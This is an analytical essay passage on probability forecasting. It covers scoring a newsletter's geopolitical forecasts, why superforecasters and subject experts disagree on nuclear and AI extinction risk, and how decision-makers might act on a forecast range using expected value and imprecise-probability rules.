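The nine forecasts left out could also change the score. They include a 42% chance of an American attack on the oil facilities at Kharg Island, a 33% chance of a major Chinese exercise around Taiwan in April and a 21% chance of at least 1,000 US troops in Iran before May. The score for all sixteen would be 0.11 if all nine turned out the way the forecasters thought more likely, and 0.39 if all nine went the other way. The seven scored forecasts are not a random sample of the sixteen, because outcomes tend to be easier to establish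 for large, well-reported events.

One of the nine also appears with two different sets of numbers. The summary of the 23 February issue gives a 12% chance (6% to 25%) that an oil tanker would reach Cuba by the end of April, while the main text gives 6.5% (2% to 15%). The main text's numbers are identical to the forecast for deadly Iranian cyberattacks in the same issue, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. Anyone scoring the newsletter would have to decide which forecast counts, preferably before learning whether a tanker arrived.

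The sample is also far too small to test calibration. It has two forecasts below 1%, two just under 40% and two in the sixties. With two events in each group, the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so whether a calibrated team looked roughly right or badly wrong would depend mostly on chance.

### Why the outcome is never inside the range

None of the seven outcomes fell inside Sentinel's ranges, and none could have, because a yes-or-no outcome counts as either 100% or 0%.

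The newsletter's forecasts of prices and dates are different because the outcome itself can fall inside or outside the range. On 9 March the team estimated that the highest price of Brent crude before April would be $135 a barrel, with a range of $110 to $150. On 16 March it estimated that major US operations against Iran would end on 19 April, with a range of 28 March to 10 May.

Once a yes-or-no question resolves, readers can still score the forecasters at each end of the range. On a strike by 8 March, the forecaster at 51% had a squared error of 0.24 and the one at 25% had 0.56. On shipping before May, the most optimistic forecaster, at 75%, had 0.56 and the least optimistic, at 50%, had 0.25. If Sentinel published each person's forecasts under a fixed label, readers could find out over a few hundred questions whether the same people are repeatedly at the end farther from the outcome.

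## Why do superforecasters and subject experts give different numbers for the same risk?

Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of catastrophe than people who study the subject. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the table, the figures for 2045 come from the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues and the rest from the XPT.

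| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

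On the XPT's nuclear questions, superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about a single deadly explosion but differed more as the outcome got worse. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters thought about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, and experts about one in 15. These ratios are rough because the person with the median answer may differ from question to question. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about war. Only thirteen nuclear experts answered the questions about 2100, and only four answered the question about a single explosion.

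The two superforecaster panels also disagree with each other. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later a panel of 41 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. A war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second event should be much more likely, even with five fewer years. The XPT took place in the first months of the war in Ukraine, which may have raised its forecasts. The experts' medians are at least in the right order, at 3.4% for the first event and 5% for the second.

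The two groups' estimates also overlap a lot. About a quarter of the experts in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less, so they were no more worried than the median superforecaster.

### Would a Londoner die in a nuclear strike?

Medians show only that two groups disagree. In a public argument in 2022, both sides broke their estimates into steps, so readers can see where their reasoning differed.

Between 6 and 10 March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated the risk of dying in London from a nuclear strike in the next month. Samotsvety (2022) published the estimate to help people decide whether to leave major cities. The correct answer would be the percentage of people in London who died in a strike, or zero if no nuclear weapon hit the city.

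Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America who had worked on the New START arms treaty for the US Senate, then published a critique with his own estimate. The table compares his figures with Samotsvety's, which leave out the highest and lowest forecasts.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO kills somebody in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
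| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of those still there who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death in the next month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Samotsvety expressed its aggregate estimate, a 0.0024% chance of death, as lost time. Someone with 50 years left to live would lose about ten hours on average. Samotsvety reports that its eight forecasters' estimates ranged from less than a minute to about two days, so the highest was at least 2,800 times the lowest. Scoblic's estimate comes to almost seven days, which is higher than anyone's on the team but proportionally much closer to the team's aggregate than its lowest forecast was.

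Scoblic objected mainly to the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would stop before reaching London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war, and London contains the kind of command centres and political leadership that Russian doctrine treats as targets. Scoblic also doubted that relations between the nuclear powers had become more stable since the Cold War, because most of the arms control treaties had collapsed.

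He calculated his own first step differently. He put the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year at 5%, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%, which gives 1.25% a year or about 0.10% a month. The 25% combined his judgment with an informal survey of nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely. He noted that the risk would vary from month to month, since conventional fighting would probably come first and give Londoners time to leave.

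Samotsvety replied that evacuation explained about a factor of three. Its forecasters were thinking of readers who would leave at an early warning sign, while Scoblic had pictured people trying to get out after a nuclear war had begun in Europe. He agreed that leaving early would give someone a much better chance, but he still wondered how many readers would leave, and stay away for months if necessary.

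The team attributed a further factor of 1.5 to 3 of the difference to the baseline risk of nuclear war. Scoblic had taken an estimate of 0.38% a year from an earlier analysis by Luisa Rodriguez and raised it to 0.65%. The 0.38% was an arithmetic mean of several forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds would have been 0.13%. Scoblic accepted the correction, but it shouldn't change the total in the table, because the multiplication uses the 5% and the 25%, not his 0.65%. With the same evacuation figure for both, Scoblic's estimate is still about 5.5 times Samotsvety's, mostly because they disagree about how likely a nuclear war is to spread to London.

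Neither side had much evidence on that question. Scoblic thought even odds a reasonable starting point and then moved up to 65%. Samotsvety answered that a hard question need not have an answer near 50%. It listed four possible outcomes, which were an isolated accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe and a war that reached cities such as London. Someone with no other information should give each 25%, it argued, and then lower the last one because of the fear of retaliation against Moscow. Scoblic asked why there should be four. If "confined to Ukraine" is split into one battlefield, one region and the whole country, the list has six outcomes and London's share falls to 17% without any new evidence. Scoblic's own 50% has the same weakness, since it comes from a list of two.

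Scoblic and Samotsvety resolved another disagreement before the critique came out. Scoblic first took the question to be about one small "tactical" weapon, which he thought would kill about 8% of the people in central London. Samotsvety explained that the question covered a range of attacks, including larger weapons, and he then accepted 78%. If nobody had asked, his total would have been about 0.004%, less than twice Samotsvety's, and the two estimates would have seemed to confirm each other even though they differed on nearly every step.

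The wording of the time period can cause similar trouble. In March the team put the chance of a strike on London at about 0.01% for one month. In its October update, Samotsvety (2022) gives about 0.02% "for the next 1-3 months". The estimated monthly risk had doubled if that means one month, but had fallen by a third if it means three.

### Do superforecasters rely more on history?

A common explanation is that superforecasters start from how often an event has happened, while experts start from the ways it could happen. The XPT's written arguments partly support this. Forecasters with low estimates of nuclear risk pointed to the decades without nuclear war, and those with higher estimates gave more weight to Cold War near misses. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

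Applying history mechanically would have given much higher numbers than either group did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, puts the chance of another m years without an event, after n such years, at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, it implies a 50% chance of one in the 78 years to 2100. Superforecasters gave 4% and experts 8%, so both groups must have relied on more than the record. One argument in the XPT was that killing a tenth of humanity is very hard without either a huge attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter.

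Longer experience with a risk doesn't seem to narrow the gap between superforecasters and experts. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years and with advanced AI for very few, yet the ratio between the two groups' estimates is about the same for extinction through nuclear war as for extinction through AI.

### Do experts know something that superforecasters don't?

Knowledge of nuclear weapons doesn't seem to explain why the XPT's specialists gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, because other experts gave about the same number as the specialists. The median was also 8% among 45 experts from other fields, and 7.2% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. These are final answers, so some of these experts may have deferred to the specialists during the discussions. But the college graduates whom FRI surveyed separately had no specialists to defer to, and their median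 was 10%.

The 2024 survey gives similar results. The experts' estimates did not differ significantly with their years in the field. The public's median, 10%, was again the highest. The superforecasters had given the subject at least as much thought as the experts. The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the two questionnaires, and the median expert spent about seven and a half.

Williams and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two groups' views on the main controversies: whether nuclear deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, whether nuclear energy helps weapons to spread and whether the world should aim for total disarmament. A survey of this size could miss a modest difference in views, but only a large one could explain a fivefold gap in the probability of catastrophe.

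Experts and superforecasters also largely agreed about which events would increase the risk, although their initial estimates differed. Both groups would roughly triple their estimates after either fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people or a nuclear launch by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack.

Expert knowledge can still help with a specific question, such as which buildings in London a Russian planner would target, even if it doesn't help much with the overall probability.

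### Do worried people become experts?

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it, and may also be more willing to join a tournament about existential risk. According to a commenter quoting the XPT report in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to existential risk.

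The XPT's estimates were highly correlated across subjects. Participants who gave a high probability of disaster from AI tended to give high probabilities for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe explains this more easily than specialist knowledge does, since few people are experts on all three.

The connection with effective altruism can't explain everything, though. Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known writers on these risks, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at 0.1% over about a century. The XPT's nuclear experts put extinction alone, a narrower outcome, at 0.55%. If they had simply absorbed the movement's views, their estimate should have been lower.

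Nuclear specialists haven't always given higher risk estimates than other people. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes a 1997 survey in which 34 people estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years. The 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, gave an average of 11%, while the other participants averaged 18%.

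The 2024 survey includes a small test of whether people exaggerate the importance of their own subject. Experts who had chosen to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula gave a median 28% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred, would start there, compared with 20% among other experts. The same comparison showed no significant difference for Russia and NATO, China and the United States, or India and Pakistan. People affiliated with advocacy groups tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe and people affiliated with governments lower ones, but both groups were too small to be sure.

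Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by answering questions about the next few months, where it often works to assume that little will change. One XPT participant thought that experts tend to overrate the risks and superforecasters tend to underrate them. This seems the most likely way that selection contributes to the gap, though nobody has measured either bias.

### The trouble with one percent

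Some of the gap may come from how people use small numbers. The table shows the median chance that each group in the 2024 survey gave to various events before 2030.

| Event before 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 30% | 25% |
| China invades Taiwan | 19% | 25% |
| Another state acquires nuclear weapons | 5% | 1% |
| A state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 0.5% | 1% |
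| A terrorist group or other non-state actor acquires one | 0.3% | 1% |
| A state launches one after a false alarm | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 0.05% | 1% |

The two groups gave similar probabilities for the two most likely events. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about new nuclear states, as they had been in the XPT. But the median expert forecast was exactly 1% for four very different events and 1.3% for a fifth, while the superforecasters' medians for the same five events differed by up to a factor of 100.

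Many experts seem to have written 1% to mean "very unlikely". In an FRI experiment, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk fell sharply after a change of format, which shows how much such habits can matter. But some experts did use smaller numbers: a quarter of them put the risk of an accidental explosion at 0.01% or less, while another quarter put it at 10% or more.

Rounding to 1% can account for a twentyfold gap on accidents. It can't directly explain why the median expert gave a 5% chance to a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, because anyone who believed 1% could have written 1%. Rounding might still contribute indirectly, if experts reached their estimates by combining several smaller probabilities that had each been rounded up.

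### Why argument didn't settle it

Participants in the XPT were paid to argue with each other for four months, and neither side moved much. This suggests that the gap didn't come mainly from missing information, because sharing what they knew should then have brought the two sides closer together. Karger and colleagues add that the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. People who think most others already agree with them have less reason to look for a better argument.

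The setting probably made disagreements harder to resolve. Two participants later blamed the written format. One had wanted to arrange calls to find out why people disagreed, and the other suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project on a single dispute, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and the institute could explain only about one of those points.

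The two sides were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore think AI could go badly wrong, and part of their disagreement with the concerned group is about how soon that could happen and which outcomes count.

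### Who is better at forecasting decades ahead?

The two groups have been about equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved, but those covered no more than three years. The best evidence on longer periods comes from a study in which Tetlock asked people, in 1988 and 1997, to forecast slow changes in world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power, and in 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. They spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were 0%.

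| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Other participants' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

These scores use the 0-to-1 scale. The proliferation specialists were clearly more accurate than the other participants. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule that always predicted no change, and even one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their accuracy did not come from predicting that every country would go nuclear.

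Specialists in borders had no such advantage. They scored slightly worse than everyone else, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Borders were harder for everyone to forecast, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps where specialists have learned durable causes, such as what it takes to enrich uranium. Building a bomb takes years and leaves traces, whereas a secession can depend on one leader or one referendum.

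The study is small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' lead rests largely on those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

It also can't show whether superforecasters' skill lasts for decades, because the comparison group was educated people without forecasting records. It does show that knowledge of the subject improves forecasts on some long-range questions. A superforecaster team estimating which countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050 therefore has good reason to consult proliferation specialists. There is much less reason to expect subject specialists to help with a question about secession.

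The study's forecasts of nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on a single outcome. The proliferation specialists gave lower chances of nuclear use by 2022 than the others did, and they scored better because none occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 versus 0.73). The longer-range forecasts give no reason to prefer the specialists' view either, since they put the chance of nuclear use within a century at 40% and the other participants put it at 42%.

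### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used to pay participants for predicting other people's answers, avoids this delay. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, and award larger prizes for closer predictions.

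In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) used the method when they asked panels of superforecasters how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can ever score these forecasts, because we can't observe the same outbreak both with and without a mask mandate, for example. The panels largely agreed on how to rank the policies, and the researchers consider the ranking reasonable even in hindsight.

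The method depends on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people who estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, the others have to do it too, because they can't match that person's answer any other way.

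Effort doesn't remove the pressure to conform. If a forecaster reads an important article in a language that few people know, they earn the most by ignoring it unless the other group has seen it too. Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. But the target is the group's median, and the roughly five people who find the article won't move the median much unless they persuade many others. The method therefore works best for evidence that spreads easily and worst for an unusual insight that most people reject.

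The 2024 nuclear survey also used reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted the experts' answers, as an early guide to whose forecasts to trust, but the results conflicted. The experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe was 5%. The third of experts who predicted that median worst gave a median 25% chance of catastrophe themselves, while the best third gave 2%, which seems to favour the less worried experts. But the experts who best predicted the expert group's answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe.

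The first result may be partly due to measuring errors in percentage points. People often assume that others think as they do. If the median answer is 5%, someone who believes 40% might guess that it is 30% and miss by 25 percentage points, while someone who believes 0.01% might guess 0.1% and miss by only 4.9 points, although that guess is 50 times too low. Ranking people by percentage-point error will therefore make worried people look like worse judges of others. This could also explain the XPT's finding that better predictors of other people's answers gave lower risks, if FRI measured errors this way.

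## How should a reader use a range such as 0.1 to 2.0 percent?

Suppose a newsletter prints this forecast: "0.5% (0.1% to 2.0%) that an event killing 10 million people happens within a year." It summarises the five forecasts from earlier examples (0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 2.0%), which the newsletter doesn't list. A government is deciding whether to fund a programme that would make such an event less likely. It first has to establish what question the forecasters answered, what the range measures and who took part. It then has to convert the forecast to the period it cares about, choose one probability to act on, and allow for mistakes all the forecasters may share.

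### Establish the event and the deadline

A war could begin in November and kill 4 million people before the deadline and 12 million in all. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, the war counts if only its start must fall within the year, but not if the deaths must too. A nuclear war could kill 3 million people directly and many more through famine, so the reader also needs to know whether indirect deaths count. If half of the events that the forecasters had in mind would pass 10 million deaths only after the deadline, a 0.5% chance under the rule that the deaths must fall within the year would be a 1% chance under the rule that only the start must.

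Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that nuclear war is a type of event that could happen more than once. A question about its probability therefore has to specify which war, or ask about at least one war within a stated period.

The publication date also matters. If a one-year forecast is four months old and the event has not happened, a 0.5% chance spread evenly over the year has fallen to about 0.33% for the remaining eight months.

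### Find out what the range measures and who made it

A range such as 0.1 to 2.0 percent could run from the lowest forecast to the highest, cover the middle half of a panel's forecasts, show the uncertainty in the panel's median, or show one person's uncertainty. Publishers don't always explain which they mean. One Sentinel subscriber at first thought the newsletter's numbers might come from prediction markets.

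The arithmetic mean matters most for the decision, and the type of range and the number of forecasters limit what it can be. If five forecasts range from 0.1% to 2.0% and their geometric mean is exactly 0.5%, their arithmetic mean must be between 0.74% and 1.0%. If 0.5% is instead their median, the arithmetic mean must be between 0.64% and 1.02%, so in both cases it is higher than the headline 0.5%.

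Suppose the same range covers the middle half of eighty forecasts, with a median of 0.5%. About twenty people gave 2.0% or more, so the mean is at least 0.65%, but it could be far higher. If those twenty averaged 10%, the mean would be above 2.6%. Two panels could therefore have the same published range and median even though one panel's mean was four times the other's.

From here on, the range runs from the lowest forecast to the highest, and the arithmetic mean of the five is 0.74%.

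### Convert the horizon

If an event has the same chance p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.74% a year, the chance over ten years is 7.2%.

Compounding 0.74% over ten years treats it as the known annual risk, when it is an average of five competing estimates. Converting each estimate separately gives ten-year chances of 1.0%, 3.0%, 4.9%, 7.7% and 18.3%, which average 7.0%. This is slightly lower than the result from compounding the average, because each year without the event makes the lower estimates more likely to be right. The difference is small over ten years, but over a century compounding the average gives 52%, while converting each estimate separately gives 43%.

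The assumption of a constant rate usually matters much more. Baum and colleagues explain why it is doubtful for nuclear war. A government's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises and falls with international tension and false alarms, and its threshold for using them depends partly on who is in power. In their baseball example, Cleveland had won the World Series twice in 114 years by 2018, about 1.8% of the time, but oddsmakers gave it a one in six chance that year because it had a good team. Over ten more years, a one in six chance each year would give Cleveland an 84% chance of a title, while its historical rate would give 16%. A forecast made during a crisis similarly reflects conditions that may not last.

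The table shows three ways in which a 0.74% chance this year could continue.

| What happens to the risk | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|
| It stays at 0.74% a year | 7.2% |
| A crisis accounts for 0.5 points of it and ends within the year, leaving 0.24% a year | 2.9% |
| It doubles every three years | 23% |

The third pattern might suit a technology that is spreading quickly. A government that needs a ten-year figure should therefore ask the forecasters for one, and convert the one-year figure only if they can't provide one.

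### Choose a probability for the decision

For now, suppose the event would kill exactly 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability times 10 million, so the five forecasts imply 10,000, 30,000, 50,000, 80,000 and 200,000. If the government considers the forecasters equally likely to be right, it should average those five numbers, which gives 74,000. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 0.74%, gives the same result, while the geometric mean, 0.47%, gives only 47,000.

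The highest forecast dominates this average, as it should, because most of the expected deaths occur in the world where that forecaster is right. (If the others have heard and rejected that forecaster's reasons, halving the weight to 10% and sharing the rest equally brings the mean down to 0.58%.)

Say the programme would cut the chance of the event by a tenth, and the government is willing to pay $5 million to prevent one death. The table shows the programme's net benefit at costs of $1 billion and $30 billion.

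| Probability of the event | Expected deaths | Value of a one-tenth cut | Net benefit at $1 billion | Net benefit at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $5 billion | $4 billion | −$25 billion |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | $15 billion | $14 billion | −$15 billion |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | $25 billion | $24 billion | −$5 billion |
| 0.8% | 80,000 | $40 billion | $39 billion | $10 billion |
| 2.0% | 200,000 | $100 billion | $99 billion | $70 billion |
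| 0.47% (geometric mean) | 47,000 | $23.5 billion | $22.5 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| 0.74% (arithmetic mean) | 74,000 | $37 billion | $36 billion | $7 billion |

At $1 billion, the programme is worth buying whichever forecaster is right, so the range doesn't affect the decision. At $30 billion, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.6%. Three of the five forecasts and the published figure of 0.5% are below that, but the arithmetic mean is above it. A government that used the published figure would therefore reject a programme it should buy.

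### Should the width of the range matter?

Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the government should choose the option with the best average result, weighted by probability, so the spread among the forecasts shouldn't affect its choice. If all five forecasters had said 0.74%, the $30 billion programme would have the same net benefit of $7 billion, and the government should make the same choice.

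Many people don't choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Apparently they prefer bets with known odds. Most decision theorists regard this as a mistake, but some think it is a reasonable response to poor evidence.

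*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates three things that people mean by confidence in a probability: how far the probability rests on reliable evidence instead of prior assumptions, how widely reasonable opinions about it differ, and how much further study could change it. In an experiment with 223 national security professionals, each of the three separately affected how they judged proposals such as a drone strike or a hostage rescue.

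The width of the range matters to the $30 billion decision only if further study is possible. A quick study that revealed which of the five forecasters is right would let the government buy the programme only if the answer was 0.8% or 2.0%. This would raise the average net benefit from $7 billion to $16 billion, so the study would be worth up to $9 billion. It would be worth nothing if all five had said 0.74% and nothing could change their minds.

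However, if the study took three months and the programme gave no protection in the meantime, the delay would eliminate a quarter of the programme's benefit and reduce the study's value to $2 billion.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two presidents who had to decide whether to act or wait for more information. In autumn 2010 Barack Obama asked for more information about the compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. By the following spring, intelligence officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and the people inside might have left at any time, so he ordered the raid. In 2007 George W. Bush decided not to bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor, although analysts were more certain about it than they would later be about bin Laden. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so there was time to learn more.

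A wide range doesn't necessarily mean that more research would help. Five people may disagree about whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, and research done this month is unlikely to settle it. The government should therefore ask the forecasters who gave 0.1% and 2.0% what they disagree about and whether anyone could find the answer before it has to decide.

Reliable evidence can also matter for ethical reasons. Bush said he could justify a preventive attack only against an imminent threat, and the Central Intelligence Agency had told him it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. By the same reasoning, a speculative estimate of 0.74% might justify spending $30 billion on vaccines but not bombing another country's laboratory.

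Supporters of imprecise probability think someone with thin evidence should hold a whole set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 2.0%, and not reduce it to one number. That requires a new rule for making decisions, and several have been proposed. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, three leading rules agree with expected-utility theory when the set contains only one probability, but can lead to different choices when it contains a range.

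The most cautious of the three rules, Γ-maximin, is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. If the government does nothing, the worst case is 200,000 expected deaths, which it values at $1,000 billion. If it buys the programme, the worst case is 180,000 expected deaths plus the $30 billion cost, a total of $930 billion, so it should buy under this rule. But it should also buy at any price up to $100 billion, because the rule uses only the highest forecast, 2.0%. If the most worried forecaster had said 10%, the limit would rise to $500 billion, regardless of the other four forecasts.

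Under a rule called maximality, the government may reject an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. The $1 billion programme is better than doing nothing at every probability, so the rule excludes doing nothing. At $30 billion, buying is better above 0.6% and worse below it, so the rule allows either choice in the case where the government most needs guidance.

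E-admissibility, which *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. It also leaves the $30 billion decision open, but it differs from maximality when there is a third option, such as a $14 billion programme that cuts the risk by 4%. Doing nothing is better than this programme if the risk is below 0.7%, and the $30 billion programme is better if the risk is above about 0.53%, so the $14 billion programme is never the best choice. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, while maximality permits it because neither alternative is better across the whole range.

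A reader could also use a rule based on regret. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) proposes several. In its simplest form, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Buying the $30 billion programme could cost the government $25 billion more than doing nothing, while doing nothing could forgo $70 billion, so buying has the smaller maximum regret.

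Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that permissive rules of this kind can't be right. His argument uses two bets that together guarantee a profit, and it applies equally to bets on a catastrophe. Suppose a fund can buy a contract for $10,000 that pays $1 million if the catastrophe happens, and can then immediately sell an identical contract for $11,000. Buying is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1%, and selling only if it is below 1.1%. Both thresholds lie within the range from 0.1% to 2.0%, so a permissive rule lets the fund refuse each offer. But accepting both earns $1,000 whether or not the catastrophe happens, so refusing both is irrational.

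Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that forbids refusing both of Elga's bets, as Elga acknowledged, though it has odd consequences elsewhere. A government that uses a cautious rule should at least consider related programmes together, because the fund turns down both contracts only when it looks at the worst case of each one separately.

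Whoever is right about the philosophy, a newsletter's range is a poor substitute for the set of probabilities that these rules require, because that set should contain every probability the evidence allows, not just the estimates five people gave. The arithmetic mean, together with an estimate of the value of further study, is a better guide than the range.

### Allow for errors that the forecasters share

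A range shows where forecasters disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), for example, reports a survey that asked officials to estimate the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were overconfident, and equally so whether they were civilians or soldiers, men or women, Americans or people from other countries, so adding another kind of official to the panel would not have exposed the problem.

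Very small probabilities are especially vulnerable to a flaw in the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

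Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance of both is one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors.

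The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the newsletter's forecast, using guesses of 10% for the chance that the reasoning is badly flawed and 1% for the chance of the event if it is.

| Original estimate | After allowing for flawed reasoning |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.74% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% |
| one in a billion | 0.10% |

The correction hardly changes the mean of 0.74%, and it could have lowered it if the assumed chance had been less than 1%. It nearly doubles the lowest forecast and multiplies an estimate of 0.001% by a hundred. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the correction matters little for moderately high estimates.

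The chance that a scientist's argument is flawed can matter far more than the probability the argument produces. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster by creating a black hole. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Even a one in a million chance of a flaw, combined with a one in a million chance of disaster if there is one, gives a probability of 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

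The argument is easy to abuse, because a careless choice of numbers would give every imaginable catastrophe a 0.1% chance. The chance that a new brand of toothpaste will end civilisation is tiny even if the argument against it contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second, independent argument, since two are less likely to both be flawed than one is on its own. Forecasters may already have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case a reader who applies the correction will count them twice. It is safer to apply the correction to a model's output than to a forecaster's considered judgment.

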